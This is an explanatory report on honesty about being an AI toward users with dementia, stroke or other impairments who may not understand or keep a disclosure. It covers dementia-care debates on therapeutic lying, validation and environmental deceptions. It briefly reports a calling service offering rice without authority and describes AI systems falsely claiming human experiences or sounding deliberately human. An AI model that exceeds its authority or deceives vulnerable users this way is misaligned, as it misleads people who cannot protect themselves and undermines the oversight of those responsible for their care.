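# Honesty about being an AI when users cannot retain or understand disclosure

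## Why telling someone it is an AI may not inform them

Dementia is a lasting decline in memory, language and reasoning, severe enough to interfere with daily life. Alzheimer's disease causes most cases. In the United States, about one in ten people aged 65 and over have dementia (Carlson, *How Can AI Influence Dementia Care?*, 2026). Worldwide, 57 million people had it in 2019, and *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) cites a projection of 153 million for 2050. Some of these people now spend part of the day with a machine, such as a furry robotic seal that wriggles when stroked, a robot that leads a singalong, or a voice on the telephone that asks how they slept.

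The usual way of being honest about such a machine is disclosure, which means telling a person that they are dealing with an AI or a robot. A disclosure can be a sentence at the start of a call, a label on a screen, or a remark from the care worker who puts the seal on someone's lap. Words of this kind do have an effect on the general public. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that even brief messages presenting large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals) as machines, tools or companions changed what people believed about the systems' mental capacities.

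But a message can do this only for someone who hears it, understands it, remembers it when it matters, and lets it guide what they think and do. Cognitive impairment can prevent any of these.

### Where a disclosure fails

Sometimes a person is told that they are talking to an AI but doesn't take it in. Suppose an automated call opens with this notice, but the woman who answers is slow to shift her attention from the television and starts listening only when she hears her own name. The Star's *'They said AI saved me'* (2026) describes loud televisions as common in older people's homes. They cause trouble for the Korean calling service Talking Buddy, and noise that confuses the software can easily drown out its opening sentence too. Written labels can also fail, since *Disclosure By Design* (2026) points out that deployers can easily remove identity cues from an interface and users may ignore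 the ones that stay.

Other people hear the disclosure but do not understand it. A man told "I'm an AI assistant" may repeat the phrase correctly and think it means a human office assistant. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robotic coaching for older adults, lists three mistakes that people with cognitive disorders can make. They may be wrong about who or what controls the device, for instance by supposing that a doctor reads what they type to a medical chatbot. They may think that the feelings a robot displays are real. Or they may mistake a robot animal for a live one. Telling them "This is a robot" corrects only the last mistake at best, since someone can accept that a device is a robot and still worry that it gets lonely when they go out.

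People may also forget the disclosure, many of them in much less than a day. A resident might learn on Monday that the visitor in the lounge is a machine, then greet it as a person on Tuesday. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* points out that people with dementia may not remember a conversation with the care robot Lio the next day.

Finally, a person may understand and remember the disclosure but not believe it or not act on it. A widow might correctly tell her daughter that the evening caller is a computer program, yet apologise to it for missing yesterday's call and stay in on Thursdays so as not to disappoint it. This can happen to people without any impairment. In Inquirer's *Can AI robots replace family?*, Korea Herald reporters met four older users of AI companion robots, none of whom the article describes as having dementia. None of them called the robots machines;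 they said "human" or "family". A dementia-care professional in *Caring over computing* said of ChatGPT, "I really feel like I am communicating with a person." *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human* (Diefenbach and Ullrich, 2026) attributes the problem to the conversation itself, which feels so natural that it activates misleading ideas about what AI is.

Warm behaviour towards a machine is weak evidence of a false belief about what it is. Some Talking Buddy users invited the service to lunch though they knew it could not come. *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* reports that residents of Swedish care homes often treated robot animals as something between real and fake.

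The right remedy depends on why the disclosure failed. Someone who did not take in the words needs them repeated in a quiet room. Someone who forgets may do better with a lasting cue that the thing is a machine, such as a visible label or a mechanical voice. Repetition does not help someone who never knew what "AI" meant.

### What dementia does to memory, meaning and self-knowledge

Alzheimer's disease usually damages the hippocampus and the areas around it early, which are the parts of the brain that turn experiences into lasting memories. Memories from decades ago last longer, so a woman may be able to name everyone in her class at school but not remember what her son told her ten minutes ago. A 72-year-old Korean woman with mild cognitive impairment, the stage between normal ageing and dementia, told The New York Times (in an article republished by The Star) that she could not remember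 the name of the fruit she had just eaten and kept forgetting her door passcode.

Holding a sentence in mind for a few seconds draws on a different system, which often keeps working well into the illness. A person asked straight after a disclosure will therefore often answer correctly, but this is almost no evidence that they will remember it that afternoon. Habits and feelings can also build up without any memory of the events behind them. Someone may grow fond or afraid of a robot over several weeks, even though every session seems to be the first and the explanation has to be given again each time.

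Dementia also erodes the meaning of words, and words learned late in life tend to be among the more fragile. A woman of 88 was in her eighties when "chatbot" became an everyday word, so she may lose its meaning sooner than that of older words. She has known "robot" since childhood, but she may take it to mean a metal man in a film, so the word may not help her understand what a purring robotic cat is. In semantic dementia, a rarer form, people lose the meanings of words early but remember daily events comparatively well. A person with that diagnosis may clearly remember that somebody explained the device but not know what the explanation meant.

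Many people with dementia do not know that they are impaired. Clinicians call this anosognosia. It differs from denial because the disease has damaged the person's ability to notice the problem. A person who knows that her memory fails can rely on a note in her own handwriting, or on her daughter, to remind her that yesterday's caller was an AI. Without that knowledge, she has no reason to trust the note over her own impression that she spoke to a young man.

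A person's ability to understand and retain a disclosure can vary by the hour. Many people with dementia are more confused in the late afternoon, and swings in attention and alertness are a defining feature of dementia with Lewy bodies. Someone who understood a disclosure at ten in the morning may not understand it at five in the afternoon, and the reverse also happens.

A person with mild dementia usually understands a plain explanation. She can say what the device is and use a written reminder, but she forgets the details. When the explanation fails, it is probably because she has forgotten it or doesn't use what she knows.

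A person with moderate dementia can forget a disclosure within minutes. Chan and colleagues warn that reading becomes unreliable at this stage, which weakens every disclosure that depends on a label or on-screen text. Some people also believe, part of the time, that they are living in an earlier period of their life. Someone who believes it is 1962 and the children are due home from school may hear "I am an artificial intelligence" as just a strange thing for a caller to say.

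In severe dementia, disclosure fails at the first step because the person does not understand the words. *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness* reports that care home staff who tried video calls by robot described residents with advanced dementia as having a reduced understanding of what a conversation is, though some were fascinated by the technology. The staff wanted each resident's cognition assessed before any use of the robot. A caregiver interviewed for *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* similarly thought that a client without advanced dementia would know that Pepper, a humanoid robot, is not a person, but doubted that a client with advanced dementia would. Most people with severe dementia can still read tone of voice, touch and expression. The stages are only a rough guide, since two people with the same test score can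 differ a good deal in what they understand.

### Stroke, brain injury, delirium and intellectual disability

These expectations do not apply to everyone with a cognitive impairment. A stroke does its damage suddenly, and the effects depend on which part of the brain it damages. Damage to the language areas, usually on the left side, causes aphasia, a loss of the ability to produce or understand speech. A person with aphasia may reason and remember well but be unable to understand spoken sentences. Pictures, gestures or showing her the inside of the device may work where words do not, and once she has understood, she will probably still know next week. Other strokes leave language intact but impair attention or judgement. Thongbue Wongbandue, who died in 2025 after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot he apparently believed was a woman, had lived for years with the after-effects of a stroke.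 Recovery is also common, and fastest in the first months, so a disclosure that fails at first is worth repeating a few months later.

After a serious head injury, many people go through a period when they are awake and talking but don't form continuous memories. Telling them about a device during that period can't count as informing them. Most come out of it, but some have lasting memory problems. Others keep their memory but act on impulse, so they can know that a companion app is software and still send it money.

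Delirium is confusion that comes on over hours or days, typically from an infection, an operation or a drug. It fluctuates, can cause hallucinations and suspicion, and usually clears once doctors treat the cause, though sometimes slowly or incompletely. A talking machine at the bedside can frighten a delirious patient. If it does, the sensible course is to remove it and explain it properly afterwards. People with dementia are especially prone to delirium, so if a resident who managed well last week suddenly insists that the robot is spying on her, a doctor should see her before staff try to explain the robot better.

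Intellectual disability begins in childhood and limits reasoning and the grasp of abstract ideas. Many people with it reliably remember what they have understood, so disclosure should focus on helping them understand, by using short words, giving a demonstration, allowing time, and asking them to explain back what they were told. Asking "Do you understand?" is a poor check because some people have learned to say yes to please whoever is asking.

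### The machines

Robot pets, such as the seal PARO or the Joy for All cat, are made to look and act like animals. Most do not talk. They make an impression through fur, movement and sound, so a person has to make any disclosure in words. They are no longer used only in care homes. Kim (2026) reported in *AI robot dogs show clear results in easing depression among elderly* that a Korean province gave 100 AI robot dogs to older people living alone.

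Talking robots such as Pepper have plainly mechanical bodies, which are a constant cue that they are machines for as long as the person can interpret it. Talking robots and robot pets together make up companion robots, meaning any robots that people use for company.

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, by contrast, are built for everyone and usually receive no indication that a user has dementia.

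An AI phone call gives no visual sign that the caller is software. Talking Buddy calls tens of thousands of older Koreans and talks with them for two to five minutes in a bright female voice, while social workers monitor the results. When a woman with mild dementia wandered off, officials were able to find her because she answered a scheduled call. Talking Buddy also once offered, without authority, to send bags of rice to a resident who was short of money. A resident who mistook the software for the council might wait for the rice instead of dismissing the offer. Madrid has tried a similar service for people over 75 who live alone, with more than 5,000 calls in its pilot, and a company in Finland is testing another, according to ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026).

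Some AI companions are designed around the user's impairment. Amical, a Québec company, makes a telephone with no screen or buttons. The person lifts the handset and talks to an AI. Dementia Researcher's *Free AI Companion Phones for UK Dementia Research* (2026) reports that more than 80 care facilities in Québec use it. The same handset also carries ordinary calls from family, so the phone itself gives no clue whether the voice belongs to a relative or an AI. *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia* (Elton, 2026) describes another design, which puts an assistant in smart glasses that identify objects and guide the wearer through daily tasks.

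Until recently, voice assistants gave stock replies that probably reminded people they were talking to a machine, though nobody intended this. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) draws on 9,328 interactions between these older assistants and 26 pairs of people, each pair a person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner. One of the underlying papers takes its title from such a reply, "I don't know how to help with that". LLMs have largely eliminated these replies.

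### How far researchers have tested them

Chan and colleagues searched six databases for studies, published from January 2010 to March 2026, of conversational AI for people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and for their caregivers. Of the 40 studies they found, 24 tested robots, 12 tested text chatbots, 3 tested on-screen or virtual-reality characters, and 1 tested a telephone service. Only eight were randomised trials, and the reviewers rated no outcome in any of these at low risk of bias. They rated 7 of the other 32 studies at moderate risk, 19 at serious risk and 6 at critical risk. Twenty-six of the 40 studies enrolled fewer than 30 people.

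Some results are encouraging. In a trial with 66 people who had mild to moderate dementia, those who used a social robot called PIO gained 3.9 points on a 30-point test of cognition. In the largest trial, with 274 participants, the reductions in depression and burden were among caregivers.

The evidence is thinnest for the newest systems. Eight of the 40 studies used LLMs or other generative AI. The reviewers identify seven of these individually, and six of the seven served caregivers or people standing in for them. The seventh tested the LLM version of Kiera, a virtual-reality companion, with ten residents in long-term care. The telephone service CLOVA CareCall also runs on an LLM, and its study followed 80 people with dementia, so the count depends on how one classifies it. The review's reported 18-fold increase in the length of conversations with Kiera is best ignored, because it compares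 the average session on the old version (2 minutes 48 seconds) to the longest session on the new one (53 minutes 50 seconds).

Long conversations are a poor sign of mutual understanding. In a Japanese nursing home, residents talked with a robot system for almost 13 minutes on average, even though its speech recognition made roughly 78 errors for every 100 words. About half of the residents had dementia.

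The larger gap for deciding what to tell people is that the reviewers did not set out to collect data on whether participants knew what they were talking to. Their four groups of outcomes were cognition, social engagement and mood, caregiver burden, and acceptability and technical performance. A care home can learn from these studies that residents may well enjoy a talking robot, but very little about whether residents will remember an explanation of it.

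### The vocabulary of care, and the problem

Care workers faced a version of this difficulty long before chatbots, and the rest of this report uses four of their terms. Reality orientation means reminding a confused person of the true time, place and facts. Validation means responding to the feeling behind a confused statement without correcting the statement. A therapeutic lie is an untruth told to a person with dementia for their benefit, usually to prevent distress. Capacity is the legal ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, so someone may be able to choose their lunch but not to agree to recorded phone calls. Under the legal test in England and Wales, they need to retain the relevant information only long enough to decide.

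Suppose a care worker properly explains to a resident, in a quiet room on Monday, that the voice on the telephone is a computer program. The resident understands and agrees to the calls. On Thursday she asks whether the young lady who rings would like to come for Christmas. Nobody has lied to the resident, but she has not retained what she was told. What does honesty now require of the care worker and of the people who built the voice?

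## Correcting, going along or lying: what dementia care does

The first case in Dementia Community's *A practical guide to lying for care staff* (2026), by the nurse and researcher Jane Murray and three colleagues, is about Sandra, a woman in her eighties on a dementia unit. She keeps asking for her mother, who died forty years ago, and the healthcare assistant beside her does not know what to say. Her situation resembles that of the resident who wants to invite a computer program for Christmas. Someone can tell her the truth, but she may not retain it, and it may hurt her. Care workers have answered questions like hers for decades, and they still disagree about how they should.

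### Five ways to answer Sandra

Between 2014 and 2016 the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, held an inquiry into truth and lying in dementia care. Its panel of 21 included people with dementia, family carers, clinicians and academics, and it heard from 18 expert witnesses. *What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2022) lists the panel's five kinds of reply from least to most deceptive: telling the whole truth, looking for an alternative meaning, distracting, going along, and lying.

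The assistant could tell Sandra that her mother is dead. This would be cruel if said abruptly in a corridor, but the panel heard of staff who did it well. A widow whom the report calls Nora was searching for her husband, John. Staff took her to her own room and went through photographs and stories of his life with her, including the funeral she had attended. Nora grieved, but she was also relieved that she could stop looking for him. Doing the same for Sandra would take time, privacy and somebody who knows about her mother. Sandra might also forget by breakfast and have to learn of the death again.

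Or the assistant could say, "You're missing your mum. What was she like?" This is more or less what validation recommends, which is to look for the meaning behind the question. Sandra may want her mother in particular, or a hug, or she may be frightened or in pain. The reply contains nothing false, but if Sandra then asks, "Where is she?", the assistant has to choose again.

Distraction means introducing something new, such as an invitation to help lay the tables. It works best with something the person enjoys. The panel regarded it as a temporary measure, because whatever upset the person is still there afterwards. Carers who use it also tend to tell small untruths. In the report's example, a carer who knows where John is tells Nora "I'm not sure" before suggesting a walk to see the new tulips.

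Going along is easiest when the person has already said what she believes. If Sandra says her mother must still be at work, the assistant can answer that her mother sounds like a hard worker. But if Sandra has only asked where her mother is, she has not stated a belief to go along with, and an assistant that answers "at work" is making it up.

That would be a lie in the panel's sense, a falsehood that the carer initiates. The panel would allow one only to protect someone's physical or psychological safety. The danger may be immediate, or the person may urgently need care but lack the capacity to decide about it and have refused every alternative. For example, if she needs to wash and is at high risk of a pressure sore, a carer might tell her that a friend is coming to tea and that it would be nice to wash first, ideally after family and staff have agreed on this. If she has the capacity to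 refuse a shower, nobody may use an untruth to change her mind.

The difference between going along and lying is small. When Nora asks whether John is still at work, the carer in the report goes along with her, replying that this makes sense because it is only half past two. When Nora accuses another resident of hiding John, the carer tells her that it is only half past two and John will still be at work. Kirtley and Williamson class only the second reply as a lie, although Nora ends up believing the same thing. The difference matters because a carer who invents facts can use them to make Nora do things, which is harder for a carer who only follows her beliefs.

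The panel advised carers to start as near to the whole truth as possible and to move away from it only if it causes unnecessary distress. The panel considered some distress necessary, because grief is part of adult life. A carer whose truthful answer went badly last month should also be willing to try it again, since the person's memory or perception may have changed.

### What trials found about correcting and validating

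Reality orientation began as an attempt to rehabilitate severely disturbed war veterans, and staff later used it with confused older people. Regular reminders of the facts are meant to help people understand their surroundings and feel more in control. Critics complained that staff applied it mechanically and that constantly relearning the same facts could damage mood and self-esteem.

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health treatments, examined reality orientation in *WITHDRAWN: Reality orientation for dementia* (2007). The reviewers pooled six randomised trials with 125 people in total. Those who attended classroom sessions did better on both cognition and behaviour, by roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation on each. According to the notice, the withdrawal was administrative, because the editors moved the subject into a new review of cognitive stimulation.

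Pooling more trials gave a smaller estimate of the benefit. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Reality orientation therapy benefits cognition in older people with dementia*, pooled 11 trials and found that cognition improved by 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53). The effects on behaviour and depression, from five trials each, were about half that size and not statistically significant. Both slightly favoured the treatment, so the analysis does not support the fear that reality orientation generally makes people depressed. Chiu and colleagues recommend reality orientation as routine care.

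These results do not show that the assistant should correct Sandra. The Cochrane reviewers looked at classes, and better test scores after a course of classes are poor evidence of how a distressed woman will react to hearing that her mother is dead.

Naomi Feil, a German-American gerontologist, developed validation between 1963 and 1980. She at first excluded people whose confusion came from organic dementia, but practitioners later extended the method to them. *Effectiveness of the Validation Method in Work Satisfaction and Motivation* describes its aim as connecting with the disoriented person's inner reality through empathy, observation and particular verbal and non-verbal techniques. Its proponents consider it truthful because a practitioner can respond to Sandra's longing without asserting anything about where her mother is. *Alzheimer's disease*, an essay on the history and ethics of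 the condition, contrasts this "genuine" validation with a "pseudo" form, in which carers stage an illusory world based on the person's biography. It adds that people in advanced stages often still sense whether the person speaking to them is authentic.

The trial evidence for validation is weaker than for reality orientation. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about non-pharmacological interventions* summarises a 2003 review that found only three trials, with 116 people. In one trial, people who received validation behaved better after six weeks than people who received usual care. In another, they were less depressed after twelve months than people who received ordinary social contact. No other difference was significant, and the reviewers could not pool the trials. Two results, on different outcomes and against different comparisons, are too little to show that validation works.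 For family carers, *Social support, positive caregiving experience, and caregiver burden in informal caregivers* reports no significant difference in burden between those who used validation or reminiscence and those who did not.

So the reasons for trying validation first with Sandra are mostly ethical and practical. Validation is kind and honest, and if it fails, the assistant can still try something else.

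### How often carers lie

Most care workers say they have told untruths to people with dementia. McKenzie, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The use of therapeutic untruths by learning disability nursing students*, cite a study in which nearly 97% of dementia care staff reported doing so. Lopes, Alves and Beber (2022), in *Therapeutic lying*, found a lower figure among 72 Brazilian speech and language therapists, 47 of whom (65%) had lied to a patient with dementia for the patient's benefit. Only 17 had heard the term "therapeutic lying" before the survey, and six had learned about it in their training.

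People may underestimate how readily they tell outright lies. McKenzie and colleagues surveyed 30 student nurses who worked with people with learning disabilities, the British term for intellectual disabilities. Of the 25 who answered a question about outright lies, 17 said they never told them. The researchers also asked the students how they would respond to Alex, who becomes aggressive if asked to wear anything except his favourite T-shirt. The washing machine has ruined it, his mother has bought a similar one, and Alex asks whether this is his favourite. Ten of the 30 students gave an outright untruth, the most common type of answer. The sample is small, and fewer than half of the students invited took part, but the mismatch is a reason to observe carers as well as ask them what they do.

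For *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), Murray worked as a staff nurse on two hospital wards in north-east England for people with moderate to severe dementia. The other staff knew that she was doing research. In 338 hours over four months, she recorded 250 untruths by 63 members of staff, about three every four hours. After many of them, she checked with the speaker that she had recorded the words and context correctly.

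The study counted anything short of the whole truth as a lie, including jokes, so it does not measure how often staff deceived anyone. Its more important finding is that staff often lied automatically. When one patient was shouting for bread, a healthcare assistant said it was in the fridge, left through one door, came back through another and sat in a different chair. By then the patient had stopped shouting and did not recognise the assistant. Earlier researchers, who relied on carers' memories, had described lying as a conscious response to a dilemma.

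### Six kinds of untruth

Murray and colleagues sorted the remarks they recorded into six categories. Many fitted more than one, and the researchers assigned those to the most prominent.

Blatant lies, which the speaker starts without prompting and presents as fact, were the largest group. A nurse gave a patient paracetamol and called it "a little drink". Two others told a man the doctor had said he had to take his tablets, and one of them added that she had already taken hers. When a patient called out for "me mam", a healthcare assistant said the mother was at home and fine. The patient asked whether the assistant was sure, and then seemed satisfied. None of the blatant lies was part of a care plan.

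Avoidance means not confronting someone with an upsetting truth. When a man asked for his dead wife, a nurse said she hadn't seen her but would let him know as soon as she did. Murray and colleagues also count delaying as avoidance, as when a pharmacist promised to return to a patient in two minutes and then left the ward.

Familiarity covers names and forms of address. Some are just local habit, such as calling everyone "pet", but others are deliberate. One man had spent his career in charge on ships and still believed that he was the boss. Staff called him "Boss" because he responded to it, and they wrote this into his care plan.

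Props are objects that staff treat as something they are not. On these wards they included soft toys that staff treated as live animals, and a bar that served non-alcoholic beer. One man threw a table while demanding his money. A healthcare assistant fetched fake banknotes "from the safe", and the man put them in his trousers and walked around more calmly. Staff usually planned the use of props in advance.

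Banter is untrue, but it doesn't fool anyone. When a patient waved goodbye to the whole lounge, a nurse called back "See you later, alligator", and the patient laughed.

Going along, the last category, means joining a reality that the patient is already in. A woman who often threatened staff with legal action announced that her friend, a barrister, was coming from Leeds. The healthcare assistant said that they would make him a cup of tea when he arrived, since Leeds was a long way. The Mental Health Foundation panel might have called this a lie, because one of its examples of lying was a carer who adds to a resident's story about a visitor by saying that they can all have tea together. A care home that permits going along but forbids lying therefore needs to tell its staff whether replies like this are allowed.

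### The Lie ARM

Murray and colleagues noticed that a patient's reaction to an untruth depended less on its content than on how and why it was said. They built a reflection tool around this, the Lie ARM (Affective Reflective Model). Its three elements are motivation (whose needs the speaker was trying to meet), validation (whether the speaker showed that they had understood the patient's feeling) and genuineness (whether the concern was real, even though the words were false).

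A member of staff who uses the tool first decides which of the six kinds of untruth was told, then whether it was deliberate or automatic and whose interest it served. They then plot the exchange on the model and work out why it helped or didn't. Staff can also do this in advance, to predict whether a lie they are considering is likely to help. For example, telling Sandra that her mother is safe at home is promising by the standards of the Lie ARM if the assistant sits down, takes Sandra's hand and first says that she can see how much Sandra misses her mother, but not if she calls it over her shoulder on the way to a staff meeting.

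According to the 2026 guide, truth should be the default, but a compassionate lie can be defensible if honesty would do harm and the person does not realise that anyone is misleading them. The carer needs to know the person well to tell a helpful lie.

The research behind the tool has a serious gap. Murray set out to record untruths, so the study cannot show that a lie calmed patients better than an equally warm, honest reply would have. The warmth may account for most of the calming effect. The researchers also judged the staff's sincerity and the patient's response themselves, and one judgement could easily have influenced the other. They mostly observed the response over minutes, but a feeling can persist after the person has forgotten its cause.

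The paracetamol case raises a further problem. The nurse was kind, she was trying to meet the patient's needs, and the patient took the drink, so the exchange looks like a success on the Lie ARM. But the patient swallowed a drug without knowing it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this was covert medication and raises ethical difficulties. The Lie ARM's three elements do not include consent, however, so staff have to ask separately whether the patient could have made the decision.

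### Requiring a reason

Murray and colleagues deliberately did not rank their categories, so a joke about an alligator appears alongside a disguised painkiller. The American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser does rank forms of deception, from milder to graver, and she defends a presumption against deceiving people with dementia.

A ranking, unlike a taxonomy, leads staff to ask whether a less deceptive response would have worked. Suppose the assistant tells Sandra that her mother is coming tomorrow, and Sandra calms down. On the Lie ARM, her calming down counts in favour of the lie. Someone who starts with a presumption against deception will also ask whether "What was she like?" or a milder untruth would have calmed her. The two approaches are compatible, since staff can use the taxonomy to notice what they are saying and still presume that they need a reason to deceive.

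Professional guidance mostly supports the presumption. *Guidelines on therapeutic lying* (James, Wood-Mitchell and colleagues, 2006) recommends that managers write down when staff should not lie, separately for each resident if necessary, and teach staff alternatives to lying. *Extending the Newcastle Model* (Jackman, 2020) recommends withholding the whole truth only as part of a planned approach.

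This differs greatly from what Murray saw on her wards, where the most common kind of lie was unplanned. A care plan can't realistically cover every remark, but Sandra asks for her mother repeatedly, so her team can agree on an answer before she next asks. Otherwise, as Kirtley and Williamson describe, a resident who asks "Where's mum?" may hear from one person that she is at work, from another that she has died, and from a third that they don't know.

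### The case against lying, and the replies

Tom Kitwood, the British psychologist whose writing on personhood shaped modern dementia care, listed "treachery" among the everyday ways carers undermine people with dementia, often without meaning to. He meant deceiving someone to distract, manipulate or control them. Murray and colleagues reply that Kitwood also wanted carers to engage with the person's own psychology, and that going along with someone's story can protect their identity and dignity. This is a reasonable defence of calling the old sailor "Boss", but not of the nurses who invoked the doctor's orders to get a man to swallow his tablets.

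A lie can also destroy trust when the person detects it. Sandra may be lucid the next morning and want to know why somebody said that her mother was coming. The danger is greatest with people who are already suspicious, because they may be looking for evidence that others are lying to them. Defenders of therapeutic lying answer that insisting on the truth can damage a relationship too. The Mental Health Foundation panel considered a woman who accuses her daughter of taking her shoes. They quarrel if the daughter argues, but if she finds the shoes, hands them back and apologises for something she didn't do, her mother forgives her and relaxes. That is a fair point about trust between the two of them, but a resident with no memory problems who overhears a nurse lying to someone else has reason to wonder whether the nurse lies to her too.

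Care staff may also lie for convenience, since lying is quick and they are short of time. Among the Brazilian therapists who answered a question about when lying could be used, more than four in five chose getting a patient to take medication or attend treatment. Murray and colleagues found that lies that served the speaker tended to fail. In one case, an irritated nurse told a patient that her daughter had phoned and said she must take her painkillers, and the patient later spat them out. But such lies sometimes work, as with the patient who wanted bread, who stopped shouting without getting any. A home can't rely on self-serving lies failing, so somebody has to check whose interests a lie serves.

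One person's lie can also make others feel they have to repeat it. In *Care That Matters*, a 2026 study of nursing home staff, a confused resident got dressed to go out and asked where her husband was. Staff told her that he was at the cottage with their son, although he had died several years earlier. Care workers said they felt forced to lie when relatives had hidden the truth.

Carers who lie can suffer as well. One woman told the inquiry that always going along with her mother's beliefs was the only way to keep her mother calm, but it badly harmed her own mental health. "So all of your life becomes untrue," she said. This is an argument for giving family carers breaks and support, and against treating any one method as compulsory.

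Professional codes make lying riskier for carers. Murray and colleagues note that staff in Britain lie even when it breaks their codes of practice. Lopes and colleagues report that the Brazilian code for speech therapists makes false statements about their practice an ethical violation, but also obliges therapists to use every resource needed to promote the client's well-being. A therapist could defend a lie that breaks the first rule by citing the second. Families have more latitude, and Alzheimer's Society's *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?* advises on when it might be better to lie or not to tell the whole truth.

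### What people with dementia think

Most of this argument takes place among people who do not have dementia. People with dementia have mostly given conditional answers when researchers have asked them. Day and colleagues (2011) asked people with dementia how acceptable they would find being lied to. According to Lopes and colleagues' summary, participants accepted lies only in certain circumstances, especially to keep them safe or spare them distress from the truth.

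For *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2020), Casey, Lynch and colleagues held focus groups in Ireland with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. All of them rejected lying with the intention to deceive, but they accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in some circumstances, if the carer knew the person and meant to reduce the person's distress. These answers conflict if taken literally, because a white lie about a dead mother is also meant to deceive. The participants were probably distinguishing lies by motive, as Murray's Lie ARM does.

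These are small qualitative studies, and people who can discuss lying in a focus group usually have milder impairment than Sandra, so they are partly predicting what they will want later. Their predictions may be wrong, but they are the best evidence available about what a particular person would accept. Kirtley and Williamson therefore suggest asking people early and recording their views on truth-telling in the care plan. If Sandra had said ten years ago that she would always want the truth, or that she would rather people kept her happy, the assistant would have much more evidence of her wishes.

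### Fake bus stops

Carers can also build a deception into the surroundings. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* (Lorey, 2019) describes nursing homes that install a fake bus stop in a corridor or garden, with a bench or shelter and sometimes an official-looking sign and a timetable. German homes began doing this more than ten years before the paper was published, to stop residents from wandering off. A resident who wants to go home can sit and wait for the bus, and staff can watch her.

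The practical argument for the bus stops is that the alternatives may be worse. A resident who gets out can get lost or walk into traffic. Homes often give antipsychotic drugs to agitated residents, and these can cause sedation, stiffness, tremor, infections and earlier death. Tracking devices intrude on privacy, and disguised exits also deceive people.

Lorey's objections go beyond dishonesty. Visitors can see that the bus stop is fake and may pity or mock whoever is sitting there. The resident can't choose to leave the pretence because she doesn't know about it. It may confuse her further, and she will be hurt if she works it out. Lorey would at least keep the bus stop out of busy corridors and entrances, and points out that a board showing the home's own daily schedule is less deceptive than a false timetable. Staff who tell a waiting resident that the bus will be here in a few minutes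 add a lie to the deception.

Nobody had studied whether fake bus stops help or harm residents when Lorey wrote, so the safety argument was a guess about what works.

The Mental Health Foundation panel was more hostile to such installations, calling them "environmental lies" and advising homes to avoid them. A carer who answers Sandra can adjust to her reaction, but a painted shop front gives everyone who passes the same false impression. The panel wanted a real shop in the home, or trips to one outside. It also thought real animals and children would do residents more good, at less risk, than dolls or robot seals, though it admitted that this is hard to arrange and that the welfare of the animals and children matters too.

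## When a machine deceives a person who cannot follow the explanation

A care home that puts up a fake bus stop wants residents to believe that a bus is coming, so the bus stop is almost certainly deceptive. It is harder to judge whether a machine has deceived someone. The resident who learned on Monday that her telephone caller was a computer program, and on Thursday wanted to invite it for Christmas, has a false belief, and the calls contributed to it. But the care worker told her the truth, and the software may never have claimed to be human. Deceiving her would also not necessarily wrong her, since some deceptions are kind.

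### Four ways to end up with a false belief

The plainest case is a false statement, such as the caller telling the resident, "I've just been out with my dog." If a programmer wrote that line, the programmer has lied to her, even if she doesn't believe it. Deception, unlike lying, has to succeed, a distinction that Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, take from the philosopher Thomas Carson. A large language model can produce the line unprompted, so there may be no programmer to blame. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, reports that Isaac and Bridewell count "bullshitting", or speaking with reckless disregard for the truth, as a form of deception. That description fits the remark about the dog well. The company chose to run a system that makes such remarks, even though it didn't plan this one, and the system could have kept the conversation going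 just as well by asking about the resident's own dog.

A machine can also mislead people through its appearance or sound. An AI caller may say nothing untrue but have a young woman's voice, laugh, and pause for breath. A robot seal may whimper when its owner puts it down. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, reviewed 26 studies and could not determine which design cues lead to deception. Until that is known, it helps to ask what a feature is for. Fur makes a robot pleasant to hold even for someone who knows it is a machine, whereas an audible breath does little except make software sound human.

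A machine may also leave a false belief uncorrected. The resident remarks that the caller must be about her granddaughter's age, and the software replies, "What's her name?" Wang and colleagues note that writers on dementia care often count leaving something unsaid as deception if the person intends to mislead. Meyers (2021), in *Deception and the Clinical Ethicist*, argues that, at least at first sight, there is no morally relevant difference between lying by omission and lying outright. But nobody can keep quiet about a mistake they haven't noticed, and the software may have detected only a cue to ask about family. A social worker who reads the transcript will see what the resident believes, so the decision to say nothing is the social worker's. The consequences of the belief also matter. Letting a remark about a granddaughter pass is much less serious than saying nothing while the resident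 buys the caller a train ticket.

In the remaining case, someone has told the person the truth and the person has forgotten it.

### Telling the truth to someone who forgets it

One can argue that nobody is deceiving the resident on Thursday. She agreed to the calls on Monday after a proper explanation, then forgot because of her illness. A doctor whose patient forgets a diagnosis has not deceived the patient. If people became deceivers whenever their listener forgot, honesty with someone whose memory lasts ten minutes would require repeating the same fact all day. Her agreement also deserves respect because it was her own decision, and if it lapsed whenever she forgot it, she could never make a lasting decision for herself.

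The opposing argument is that her illness explains why she forgot she was talking to a machine, but not why she believes a young lady rings her. She believes that because the voice sounds like a young lady's. Each call produces the mistake afresh, and by Thursday she remembers nothing that would correct it. Everyone involved could have foreseen this. A disclosure she has forgotten doesn't warn her during later calls, and a company that knows she will forget should find another way to inform her. The company could even profit from her forgetting, since it could point to its disclosure on the first day while keeping a customer who thinks she has a friend.

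The first argument is right about the care worker, and the second is right about the calls. Telling the resident on Monday was honest, whatever happens later, but it doesn't excuse what the machine does on Thursday. If the operator could easily make the voice sound less human and chooses not to, the operator is partly responsible for the resident's mistake.

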